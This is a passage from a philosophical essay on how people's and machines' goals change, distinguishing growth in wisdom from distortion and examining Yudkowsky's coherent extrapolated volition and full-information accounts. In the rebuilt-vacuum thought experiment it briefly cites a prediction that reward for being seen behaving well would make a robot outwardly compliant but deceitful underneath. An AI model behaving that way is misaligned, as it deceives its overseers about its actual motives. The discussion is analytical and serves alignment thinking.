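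None of these experiments measured final goals. A woman who writes about her divorce in the third person may see her husband's point of view more clearly and use it to get the house. In that case, distance makes her more capable without changing her goal. But suppose Laura asks in her diary why Laura is so angry, and writes that Laura is mostly afraid of what her mother will say. She now knows something about her anger that she may not like. If she has a second-order desire to stop living for her mother's good opinion, she has a reason to change her goals as well as her tactics.

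### Words from other people

The diaries worked through language, which also lets people learn from lives they have not led. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example could suspect herself of snobbery only because she had the idea of a snob. She inherited that idea from generations of people who had noticed that some dislikes are really about rank and had come up with a word for it.

Teachers do something similar for individual people. Without her teacher, the music student might have enjoyed only the loud parts for the rest of her life. She also had to trust him before she could hear for herself whether he was right, and students who trust a bad teacher start out equally unable to judge him.

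### Why most goals stay where they are

Although goals can change in many ways, most people don't want something different every few years. A man who loves his children, his garden and his football team at forty will very likely still love them at forty-five. He sees the same friends, who approve of the same things and would think less of him if he dropped his commitments whenever he had a new idea. His habits also keep bringing him the rewards that formed them.

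Ways of reasoning also persist, though far from perfectly. On the questionnaire that Cheng and colleagues used, people's scores have a correlation of 0.48 with their scores two years later, so people who reason well about conflicts now are more likely than others to do so then.

Age doesn't seem to help as much as one might hope. In their third experiment, Grossmann and Kross compared people aged 20 to 40 with people aged 60 to 80 and found that the older group reasoned no more wisely about their own conflicts. The two groups grew up in different times, so the comparison can't show how any one person develops. But the older people had lived for decades with second-order desires, imagination and plenty of advice, so having the features that make growth possible does not mean that a person will grow.

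### Rebuilding the vacuum

Suppose an engineer gives these features to Flint's vacuum one by one. She begins by deleting its utility function. In its place she installs a reward signal, which is 1 when the dirt sensor fires and 0 when it doesn't. The vacuum now keeps a value *V* for each activity and adjusts it after every attempt:

new *V* = old *V* + 0.1 × (reward − old *V*)

The vacuum does whatever has the highest value. The value of cleaning soon settles at about 0.8, because some of the floor is already clean. But the sensor has a loose wire, so it also fires whenever someone plays the piano. The charging dock is next to the piano, and the family's daughter practises every evening. The value of sitting beside her starts at 0, reaches 0.52 after a week, and overtakes the value of cleaning on the sixteenth evening. From then on, the vacuum waits by the piano instead of cleaning.

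The vacuum's goals can now change, and nobody planned the new one. But the vacuum understands nothing about music, and if the engineer tightened the wire, the same formula would gradually remove the new goal. The vacuum is in much the same position as the Dutch patient.

Next she gives it a liking for quiet, but no rule for weighing quiet against clean floors. When the two conflict, it forms a preference from whatever its sensors picked up last and stores the result as a precedent. If the first conflict comes just after a door has slammed, it chooses quiet, then and in later conflicts. It has settled a conflict, as people do, but its lasting preference depended on when a door slammed.

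The engineer then lets the vacuum form desires about its desires. If it bases them on the values it already has, it will approve of waiting by the piano, because that leads to more time there. If she writes out a list of approved desires instead, she has only given it another fixed goal. The new ability won't change the vacuum's goals until it has some other basis for judging what it wants.

So she tries approval, first by pressing a reward button whenever she sees the vacuum behaving well. Byrnes predicts that this would make a robot want its owner to notice it following the rules, while being ruthless and deceitful underneath. To get something closer to human pride, she would need a signal that responds to what the vacuum is thinking, including when it is alone. She manages this somehow, and the vacuum begins to drop desires that the residents would dislike.

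Unlike a vacuum with the fixed goal of doing whatever its owner wants, the rebuilt vacuum acquires wants of its own and may keep some of them after the family has moved away. Its goals no longer change only by accident, but they now depend on the residents' tastes, so in a spiteful household it would learn to enjoy frightening the cat.

Suppose the vacuum is next given feelings about imagined situations and the ability to picture itself from outside. When it discovers the loose wire, it imagines another vacuum sitting faithfully beside a piano because of a bad connection, and finds the sight a little ridiculous. The original vacuum would have carried on regardless. This one may give up the piano, or it may decide, like a man who loves his home town, that it doesn't care how the attachment began. Either way, it is responding to what it found out, because it would have had nothing to reconsider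 if the sensor had been sound. Understanding now has some part, for the first time, in what happens to its goals.

Finally the vacuum learns to talk, and the engineer adds *sympathy reward*, a related drive that Byrnes connects with compassion in *Social drives 1*. The daughter mentions that the floors have to be clean because her baby brother crawls on them and puts everything in his mouth. This remark would have been useless to the original vacuum, but the rebuilt one pictures the baby choking on a button, is distressed, and starts checking the floor of his room first. Some months later, it stays in its dock all afternoon even though the hall is covered in mud, because the baby has only just fallen asleep and it doesn't want to wake him.

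The vacuum has learned what clean floors are for, which Flint said his vacuum would never do, and it now wants something else for its own sake. No single part of its mind produced this change. Without imagination, it would have treated the daughter's remark as just another fact about babies. If it had valued only the piano, neither the wire nor the baby could have counted against it. Approval may matter less than Byrnes believes, though, because a vacuum that had plenty of sympathy but didn't care about anyone's opinion might still have stayed in its dock.

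The engineer now seems to be building a small person rather than improving a vacuum, and she has done several things that no real engineer knows how to do. Byrnes says nobody knows how to build approval reward into a machine, and he expects machines without it to reflect on their desires and mostly keep them. He allows that language models already behave somewhat as if they had approval reward, because they learn by imitating people, but researchers disagree about how deep or lasting this is.

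### What else the same features allow

A man can start to crave cigarettes, unlike the original vacuum, because his brain turns rewards into wants. He may go on wanting something after the reward has shrunk, which is why neuroscientists distinguish *wanting* from *liking*. A smoker's craving can grow stronger over the years while he enjoys each cigarette less. He may also have seen the X-rays, pictured his funeral, and wished every morning that he did not want to smoke. In that case, understanding has affected his second-order desires but has not yet changed his craving.

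Reflection can change someone without helping them. Daniel, a lonely student, goes to a free supper and meets a group who are delighted to see him. They ask about his life and listen to the answers. After some weeks they teach him to call his old life "sleepwalking", and when he looks back at himself as an outsider would, he agrees with them. He is ashamed of how much he misses his sister, because his friends have taught him to call this attachment. They ask him to imagine her waking up one day too, and he weeps. Within a year he has given them his savings and stopped answering her letters, and he wants above all to bring in other lonely students.

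The mental abilities that let people change their goals worked normally in Daniel. He resolved a conflict among his wants, disowned some desires and endorsed others, took an outside view, used his imagination, and learned from people he trusted. The conformist did all of this as well. Daniel's friends were even partly right, since he had been drifting and was unhappy.

Daniel's friends could not change the goals of a mind without these features. The vacuum, for example, could be present at a hundred suppers and still have the same goals. But the widow and her orchard could not change such a mind either, so it may not be possible to give a mind the openness that the conformist needed without exposing it to what happened to Daniel.

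People have many words for the difference between the two, and Byrnes jokes about how they choose among them: "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed". Daniel's sister says the group has brainwashed him, while Daniel says he has woken up. He remembers the suppers as fondly as the conformist remembers the orchard.

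## Telling growth in wisdom from distortion

It would be easy to side with Daniel's sister if his new friends had lied to him, but a person's goals can apparently go astray without any lies. A novel could, for example, regularly turn its readers into egoists even though it contains no false statements or mistakes in logic. Henry, who gives a tenth of his salary to a hospice and tries to live for other people, learns on good authority that this novel would convert him too. He would call that brainwashing today, but after reading the book he would say it had shown him a freer and more honest way to live.

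Or imagine a machine that fills its users with bliss. Regular users come to value it above everything else, including their work and friends. It acts on the brain's reward system much as travel, good food and falling in love do, but more strongly. Vera used to think pleasure was a fairly minor part of life. Since trying the machine, she says she had no idea what she was missing. Her brother says she is addicted, even though she enjoys it.

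### Being glad of the change

Regret is a warning sign that a person's goals have changed for the worse, but gladness is only weak evidence that they have changed for the better. A man who bitterly regrets taking up gambling has probably changed for the worse. A woman who stopped drinking six years ago and has never regretted it has probably changed for the better, but Daniel and Vera are glad too, and Henry would be. Someone who comes to want something new will usually be pleased with whatever made him want it. If a hypnotist could make a man live for paperclips, she could probably also make him remember the session as the day he learned what mattered.

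People's contentment can be misleading even when nobody has tried to change them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unknowingly adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Similarly, a girl in a village with no school for girls may long to read when she is seven and sincerely say at seventeen that reading is for men. Her contentment does not prove that her goals are sound, because if it did, the village could improve them further by denying her everything else she wanted.

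Elster thought we can rule out this kind of adaptation if the person was free to choose either way. If a school opens, and the girl tries it for a term and still prefers the farm, the lack of a school no longer explains her preference. The test works for her but is too strict for some people. Suppose a concert pianist loses two fingers, grieves for a year, takes pupils because he needs the money, and ends up loving teaching more than he loved performing. He had little choice, yet most people would say he had grown.

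Elster also observes that people who adapt without noticing tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who deliberately reshape their desires tend to see more good in what they can have. The pianist still thinks performing is wonderful. This difference is only a clue, though, since a monk who gives up his money may conclude that it was never worth much, and he may be right.

Letting the present self decide, because later selves are so easily pleased, would prevent some bad changes, but it would also block good ones and allow other bad ones. Henry would leave the novel on the shelf. Daniel would have escaped too, because an accurate description of the coming year would have appalled him on his way to the first supper. But a man who despises another race would be just as appalled to learn that he will one day marry into it, so the same rule would keep him as he is. It would also have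 approved the young manager's change, since he already longed to be ruthless.

### A chain of reasonable steps

A compromise would let a person change a little at a time, with each self approving the next. The conformist's change fits this pattern quite well. At thirty he would have been shocked by how he would end up living, but he could accept each thing he did on the way there.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagined where such a path might take him if he began by wanting to be more altruistic.

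| Self | What he thinks | What he does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | He should care more about other people | He makes himself more altruistic |
| Armstrong 2 | He should be more altruistic still | He becomes perfectly altruistic towards people and cares more about animals |
| Armstrong 3 | He can't see why people should count for more than animals | He cares equally about all sentient creatures |
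| Armstrong 4 | Nobody has clearly defined "sentient" | He extends his concern to all living things |
| Armstrong 5 | Viruses blur the line between living and non-living things | He values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty |
| Armstrong 6 | Someone could find beauty in anything | He values everything |
| Armstrong 7 | Animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks | He tries to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis |

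The first self in the table would be horrified by the last. Each self approves only the next change, judging it by standards that earlier changes have already shifted. Armstrong claimed only that he might change in this way, not that he would. He gave the last self's values no credit for having grown out of his own, since torturers could make him accept any values. Having seen where the path might lead, he wanted to change it, even if that meant being less altruistic or learning less.

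Some of the steps are plainly bad. One commenter pointed out that a blurred boundary around sentience doesn't make every living thing equally sentient. Armstrong replied to another critic that the example was only an illustration, and that readers could substitute their own. Finding the bad steps in one story is much easier than stating a rule that would exclude bad steps from every story. Yudkowsky joked about showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what to avoid, only for the AI to ask which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another commenter's continuation of the joke, the human isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI asks for a rule about which ways of doing that are safe.

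The first self could veto any step that would eventually lead somewhere he finds horrifying. But this has the same problem as letting the present self decide. One of Armstrong's readers described an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. He correctly predicts where the path leads, but his horror comes from a false picture of the people he would exclude. Another reader compared the first self to children who learn that they will one day care more about work than play and try to avoid growing up. A third suggested allowing two or three steps before the first self must consent. That might have stopped Armstrong somewhere around his concern for animals, but the number is arbitrary, and someone with worse values might need ten steps to reach the right change.

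### What did the persuading

Another test depends on how the persuasion worked rather than on approval. Some orators could convince a crowd of almost anything. If a speech would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion, the audience was not responding to the conclusion's merits. Daniel's conversion looks bad by this test, because the group could have used the same suppers and kind questions to promote nearly any doctrine. The conformist's change depended much more on what he found. If the widow had been a bully, he would have learned something quite different from an afternoon in her orchard.

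But many harmless attachments fail the test, such as a man's love of his home town or parents' love of whichever children they happened to have, and it would be odd to call these distortions. The novel passes because its readers respond to a particular picture of life, and a publisher couldn't replace that picture and expect to win over the same readers.

The test also assumes that there is a truth about how to live. We distrust the orator because his power to persuade doesn't depend on whether what he says is true. In arithmetic, there are clearly truths he could get wrong. But if there is no truth about how to live, we need some other reason to object to him.

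### Who understands whom

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both prefer. Socrates can compare his pleasures with the fool's because he knows both, while the fool knows only his own. We could apply the same idea to a single life and say that a person has become wiser if she understands her earlier self, who could not have understood her. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example meets this test because she remembers exactly why the girl seemed vulgar, and at that time she could not have seen the girl's high spirits.

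Vera seems to pass Mill's test as well, since she has known both ordinary life and the machine, while her brother has known only ordinary life. Mill's reply to cases like hers was that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have often lost the capacity for the higher ones through lack of use, so they no longer really know both. We could find out whether Vera still enjoys a long conversation or a difficult piece of work. If such things now bore her, she is a poor judge of them. But if she enjoys them as much as ever and still prefers the machine, her brother can't use Mill's test against her.

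The philosopher Charles Taylor asked for more than experience of both sides. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he argued that we can show one view is better than another, without proving it absolutely correct, by showing that moving to it from the other is a gain. For example, the move might clear up a confusion or take account of something the old view ignored. The conformist could explain what he had got wrong about being a good neighbour, and he could hardly return to his old view without forgetting what he had learned. Vera, however, can point only to her former ignorance of how the machine feels.

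Henry's case is harder to judge. After reading the novel, he might say that he used to give to the hospice partly to feel superior, and that he had never admitted it. This could well be true, and if so he has corrected an error about himself, but it wouldn't follow that the patients don't matter. A former egoist who had become generous could give an equally good account of the opposite change, saying that fear of being hurt had made him pretend to need nobody. If each convert can explain the other's mistake, we can't use Taylor's test to decide which of them is wiser.

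The test can also fail people who have grown wiser. A calm woman of seventy may have forgotten why she was so angry at nineteen. She may be much wiser now and still understand her younger self no better than her younger self would have understood her.

### Good in the ordinary way

A commenter on Flint's essay suggested worrying less about the right direction of change and looking for good processes instead. By these he meant ways of developing people's values that people themselves think are good, in the same way they think ordinary things are good.

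Someone who is changing his mind about how to live should have time, enough sleep and friends who disagree with him. He should hear the case against what he is about to do, and be able to back out without losing everyone he knows. Daniel's group led him to stop answering his sister's letters, while the widow never asked the conformist to give up anybody. An outsider can check for these conditions before anyone knows what the new goals will be, which makes this test more useful in practice than the others.

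The weakness of relying on ordinary opinion is that it can be badly wrong. In a slave-owning town, a boy might get what everyone regards as an excellent upbringing from affectionate parents and learned teachers, and learn from it to see nothing wrong with buying people. Hardly anyone would recommend a prison sentence or a death in the family as a way to develop one's values, yet some people become wiser through them.

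Reading novels is about as respectable as any process, so Henry's book passes unless we count its effects against it. Doing so isn't obviously unreasonable. A woman who trusts a certain way of thinking can start to doubt it when she sees that it would make her give up something she loves. But then she is using her goals to judge the process, so she can't judge her goals by the process alone.

### The feeling that someone is not himself

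People who worry about a change in someone like Daniel often say that he isn't himself any more, but if they like the change, they may say that he has found himself. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, gives the example of Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who becomes joyful and generous. Both versions are Scrooge, but readers tend to feel that the generous one is the real one. If this feeling were reliable, it might help us tell growth in wisdom from distortion where the tests fail.

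Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested when people attribute a change in someone's behaviour to that person's true self. In their first experiment, 130 people read about strangers who had changed morally, such as a father who went from neglecting his children to loving them, or the reverse. Participants decided whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self (the deepest, most essential part of them), from a surface self learned from society or other people, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the true self. In the second experiment, 201 people judged changes that either liberals or conservatives would welcome. Liberal and conservative participants were each more likely than the other group to attribute changes that fitted their own values to the true self.

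Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. The figures below are partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with the difference being tested, leaving aside variation the analysis attributes to other factors.

| Finding | Original experiments | Repeat |
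|---|---|---|
| Good changes reflect the true self more than bad ones (choice of true self, surface self or neither) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| The same finding on a rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Liberals and conservatives differ over which changes reflect the true self | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect shrank but was still large. The political effect was far larger than before, but Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independent, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. People also showed a weak tendency to see the true self in behaviour they thought society approved of. That would count slightly against the conformist, whose neighbours presumably thought he was no longer himself.

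The belief that people's true selves are good is hard to change. According to Strohminger and colleagues, even misanthropes hold it, and people believe it about strangers as well as themselves. When researchers told participants that a man had a bad true self, the participants accepted this less fully than people accept, without prompting, that a true self is good.

Observers' values also affect how they interpret a conflict within one person. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) reports Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement who struggled with his own attraction to men. Knobe argued that whether people see the attraction or his religious faith as the real Pierpont depends on whether they think a gay life is valuable. The writer Noah Millman suggested that, from Pierpont's own point of view, the real him is the one in conflict, because the desires and the repression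 both come from him. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects beliefs about the true self with a wider pattern, in which observers' moral views affect what they think a person values and even whether they think he is happy.

Daniel's sister may feel certain that the real Daniel is the one who used to write to her, while the man who runs the suppers may feel just as certain that the real Daniel has finally emerged. Each would feel this way even if they were only consulting their own values, so neither can treat the feeling as independent evidence that those values are right.

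But the experiments don't show that the sister is mistaken. If her values are good, consulting them may give her the right answer. Participants also judged strangers from a few sentences, while she has known Daniel all his life and may have noticed that he no longer jokes or asks about anyone outside the group. These changes could be evidence of harm whether or not Daniel has a true self.

The same doubt applies to the tests, because we have to rely on our own view of slavery to say that a test gives the wrong answer about the boy in the slave-owning town.

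### Whether there is anything to be right about

*Moral realists* believe there are truths about what matters that don't depend on what anyone wants or believes. If so, becoming wiser means getting better at seeing those truths and responding to them, and a distortion makes a person worse at it. The tests are then like checks on a witness's eyesight and sobriety, which show how reliable she is likely to be but don't settle whether she is right.

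Realists can point to the example of a man who wants other people to suffer. He knows all the facts, has no inner conflicts, went through no suspicious process, and has always approved of what he was becoming. He may pass every test, yet it is hard to believe that he has missed nothing and just has different tastes from ours. Realism also makes sense of Henry's hesitation. He already knows what he would think after reading the novel. If he still wonders whether egoism is right, he must be asking about something other than his own future opinion.

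These truths would be hard to detect. We can check a man's sense of time against a clock, but we can check his sense of what matters only against other people's judgements, which may also be distorted. Realists sometimes hope that careful reflection will lead people to agree. In the discussion of his chain, Armstrong suggested that if people with many different starting values ended up with only a few sets of values, the process would be determining the result more than their starting values did. Another commenter replied that this might mean objective morality exists. Agreement alone can't settle the question, because the bliss machine also brings everyone to the same view, and few people would take that as proof that the view is true. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it by separate routes, just as a measurement is more believable when different instruments give the same reading.

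*Anti-realists* deny that there are such truths, and they have their own thought experiment. Suppose scholars announced that they had discovered what really matters, and it was counting bathroom tiles. Hardly anyone would start counting, or think those who did were wise. It seems that nothing could matter to people in the relevant way unless they could come to care about it. Once we know what they could come to care about, a further truth about what matters appears to add nothing. A realist will reply that the story only shows how confident we are that counting tiles doesn't matter, so we would rightly conclude that the scholars were wrong. But anti-realists can also explain, without any hidden truths, why observers' judgements about the true self follow the observers' own values so closely.

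Anti-realists still need to explain what "wiser" means. They could define it by a process, so that a person's wiser self is whoever she would become with more knowledge, more imagination and a calmer mind. But someone has to choose the process, and choosing it well seems to require the wisdom it was supposed to define. If passion doesn't blind people to any truth about what matters, it is unclear why their calm judgments should have more authority than their passionate ones.

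Or they could say that each of us judges by the values we have now. Henry would then call the novel a distortion because it would make him stop caring about the people in the hospice. This doesn't commit him to thinking that egoism is just as good as kindness, because that is itself a judgement about what matters, and he rejects it. He can treat his predicted conversion as a fact about the book, much as he would treat a drug's side effects, and decide not to read it. Even if he learned that endless reflection would make him cruel, he could refuse to follow that later self, and by refusing he would partly decide who to be.

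The drawback is that the man who despises another race can reject his kinder self in the same way. Henry can oppose him, argue with him and try to introduce him to his neighbours, but he can't say that the man has missed a truth about what matters that holds for both of them.

If Vera's brother is a realist, he has to consider that she may have discovered something, since he has never tried the machine. If he is an anti-realist, he can object to what she has become without claiming she has made a mistake. Either way, he could ask her to spend two months without the machine, among people she used to love, before she decides how to spend the rest of her life. She might agree, enjoy their company, and still go back to the machine as soon as she could.

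## Whether the wiser person's wishes can be worked out in advance

Vera can find out what she would want after two months without the machine by going without it for two months. But anyone who has to act on those wishes today must predict them. Yudkowsky's plan for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires a powerful AI to make such predictions about everyone alive, and to allow for far bigger changes than two months could bring. The plan can succeed only if there is a fact about what each person would want if they were wiser, and if the AI can discover that fact before they become wiser.

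### The definition, phrase by phrase

Yudkowsky's definition begins with changes the AI should imagine making to people before it consults them. The first is that they "knew more". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him: he would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen B, he was after the diamond and not the box, and he would have asked for B if he had known. In other cases these reasons conflict. If somebody put Vera's brother in the bliss machine, he would not be disappointed and would later be glad, but he was not after bliss.

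The second change is that people "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking more cleverly. A man who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see, after another week's thought, how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Both changes add capability, as they would for the robot vacuum.

The next phrase, "were more the people we wished we were", is supposed to add wisdom. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up this justification. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that he will stop believing in such beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. It then works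 out that if he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred would want.

This extrapolation does remove a final goal, because Fred wanted Steve dead out of hatred and not as a means to anything. But it does so by strengthening Fred's existing wish to be a certain sort of person, and by itself the third phrase would strengthen whatever ideal a person had. The young manager who admired his ruthless boss also wished to be a certain sort of person, and the same step would make him more ruthless. Perhaps he would admire the boss less if he knew more about the people they sacked, in which case the first phrase would correct the third.

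Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". He did not want the AI to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell, since people influence one another as they mature, and he hoped some of that influence would make them nicer. But Daniel also matured alongside the people at the suppers. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might leave out influences that are not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trashy television. To do so, it would need a way to tell good influences from bad ones.

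The rest of the definition is about how to use the results.

| Phrase | What it asks of the AI |
|---|---|
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where people's later decisions are unpredictable |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and give strong, settled wishes more weight than weak, confused ones |
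| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Leave out any desire that the person would want it to leave out |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that |

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky imagines a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity losing to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. If the AI could measure strength on one scale, and each person in the minority cared seven times as much, the minority would win by 70 to 60. Arbital suggests that people who care about animals could therefore rely on the procedure without having to control it. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in such a future, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

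Some disagreements will remain, and Arbital recommends that the AI not try to settle them. If people agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If the calculation found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital would treat this as a fault in the method. That is sensible, but it means the designers would judge the method partly by whether they liked its answers.

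### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, including *spread* and *muddle*. Spread is unpredictability. An extrapolation has some spread if the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that a man will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Fred's wishes are muddled if he won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if it is, but is still indignant when box A is empty.

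*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes immediately, so its distance is short. He would need a long education and a lot of argument before he saw that he did not really want Steve dead, which Yudkowsky calls a medium distance. At a long distance, Fred would not understand the result at all.

A wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, thousands of their later decisions may be unpredictable. But a man who can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

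Yudkowsky thought that a distant self should find it easier to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not to make them fill their lives with cheesecake now. In the same paper, though, he decided against building in such rules from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

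If spread and muddle became too great, the AI would put the question aside, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. This is a good precaution against uncertainty that the AI can detect, but a bad model of Fred could consistently give the same clear but wrong answer.

Yudkowsky thought friends should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, because people are bad at it and too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further, since he saw no kindness in giving Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it. But Fred can check a short extrapolation by opening the box. If the AI extrapolates much further and its answer makes no sense to him, he can't tell whether the answer is what he would want if he were wiser or the result of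 a fault in the program.

### Older accounts of the informed self

Philosophers used the idea of a better-informed self long before 2004, mostly to define what is good for a person. According to *full-information accounts*, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt's version required only the information available to her. Railton (2003) explains in *Facts, Values, and Norms* that a person's present wants can't define what is good for her because they often reflect ignorance or confusion, as people discover with hindsight.

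The informed self's own wants are also an imperfect guide for the actual person. A self that knew everything would never want to look up a train time, and a brilliant one might want to work on a mathematical problem that means nothing to the actual person. So Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want. A wiser Fred might have no use for diamonds himself but could still want today's Fred to choose box B.

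Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. For example, to compare her possible first kisses with full knowledge of each, a person would have to experience them all, but she could experience only one as someone who had never kissed anybody. The difficulty also applies to bigger choices. A woman who had served twenty years in the army could not then learn what it is like to enter a convent at eighteen. If she forgot the army first, she could learn about the convent but could not compare the two. David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb also doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast all her options.

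Sobel also argued that people can value things as they do partly because they have the limits these accounts remove. Someone who knew from the start how each friendship would end might not care about their friends as other people do.

David Enoch raised a different objection, that people who believe someone's desires determine what is good for her have no reason to idealise those desires. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, Enoch thought, correcting someone's desires makes sense only if they are supposed to detect something that is good for her whatever she desires.

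Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a person who desires something under a false description does not, in a sense, desire the thing as it is. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps help her know what each flavour is like, and the testers don't need a prior view about which one she ought to prefer.

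The reply works well for ice cream, because tasting pistachio does not change what she looks for in it. It is less convincing when the experience changes her standards, as it changed Vera's. Sobel's defence also covers only part of Yudkowsky's definition. It explains why people should know more, and perhaps why they should think for longer, but an accurate forecast of Steve's death would not make Fred hate him less. Extrapolating Fred as the person he wishes he were therefore needs another justification. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses its strong rationale to the extent that it fails to forecast accurately.

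### Too many idealised selves

Even if one version of a person could know everything, there might be several such versions who disagreed. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that this will usually happen. His example is Greenie, who wants health, friends and an interesting life, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a conservationist in Rangat, a climate scientist in New York, a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and loves her comrades. Each is Greenie without her mistakes, and some would be appalled by the others.

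More information can make the choice harder. It removes options that appealed to Greenie only because she misunderstood them, but it also adds ones she had never heard of and would love. Horne considers choosing the idealised self most like the actual Greenie, but he sees no reason to give her present desires that authority, since idealising was meant to correct them. Several idealised selves might also be equally like her.

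The selves could vote by Borda count. Each ranks the options, and if there are ten, its favourite gets nine points, the next gets eight, and so on. The terrorist's plan would probably lose because most of the other selves would rank it near the bottom. Horne is fairly confident that some voting method could handle ties, but he objects that Greenie could never carry out the calculation herself. She might also be unmoved by the result, because the selves could have chosen the winner for incompatible reasons.

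So he proposes that Greenie choose which idealised self to trust, roughly as someone might appoint a trustee. People already do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they would not like who they would have to become to succeed. Greenie cannot survey all her idealised selves, so Horne appeals to what she would choose if she could. He acknowledges that his solution fails if there is no settled answer about what she would choose either.

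There may well be no single set of wiser wishes to work out, because the order in which people learn things can affect what they come to want. Suppose Marta has inherited a meadow and can either leave it wild or sell it as a site for cheap flats. She plans to read one book about vanishing wildlife and another about families with nowhere to live. Let *w* be the weight she gives to keeping the meadow, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. The wildlife book moves her halfway to 1, giving (*w* + 1)/2, and the housing book moves her halfway to 0, giving *w*/2. She ends at 0.375 if she reads the wildlife book first and at 0.625 if she reads the housing book first.

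| Order of reading | After the first book | After the second book | After rereading both many times in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, then housing | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Housing, then wildlife | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

If Marta keeps the meadow whenever *w* is above 0.5, its fate depends on the order in which she reads the books, although she has the same information either way. Rereading doesn't help, because the last book she reads always has the most influence. She might average the two final weights, but the average is 0.5, which is where she started. Most readers are less easily swayed than Marta, but people also meet friends, take jobs and move to cities in some order, and each of these affects what they notice next.

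### Who decides what counts as wiser

To work out what a wiser Marta would want, an AI would need to know which changes count as making her wiser. It could use a standard that does not depend on her, the standard she has now, or the one she would have if she were wiser, but all three have serious problems.

Giving Marta all the facts seems the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on her. If there are no truths about what matters, then someone with all the facts has nothing left to learn, and the rest is up to her. But no human brain could hold all the facts. Marta might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and nobody knows what such a mind would want. Suppose it recommends covering the meadow with glass rods that vibrate in a pattern she has no concepts for. It tells her that leaving the place to the larks would be a terrible mistake, and that she would agree if she understood.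 This may be true, since by hypothesis she would become that mind if she learned enough, but it doesn't follow that she should believe it. An engineer could in principle enlarge an ant's brain in the same way, and few people would think the result had any authority about what ants should want.

Knowing all the facts might also leave Marta's main problem unsolved. If she knows how many larks nest in the meadow and how many families need homes but still can't decide how to weigh one against the other, knowing everything else may not help her. The designers could specify that she should decide with a vivid imagination, in a calm mood, and with sympathy for everyone involved, but they would be choosing these conditions based on their own values.

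The designers could avoid imposing their values by using the methods that Marta herself trusts, such as taking a week over big decisions and talking to her sister. But she trusts both her first reaction and careful argument, and they often disagree. To decide which method was best for choosing between them, she would already need a method for choosing. This approach also gives her wishes about how to decide more authority than her other wishes. If she wants to be consistent and also loves the meadow, it isn't obvious why her wish for consistency should be able to override her love of the meadow.

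This option also implies that her present standard could never be mistaken. Imagine a man who believes he should read only one book for the rest of his life. An AI that extrapolated his wishes by his own method would have him reread that book. We want to say that he would choose a better method if he were wiser, which leads to the third option.

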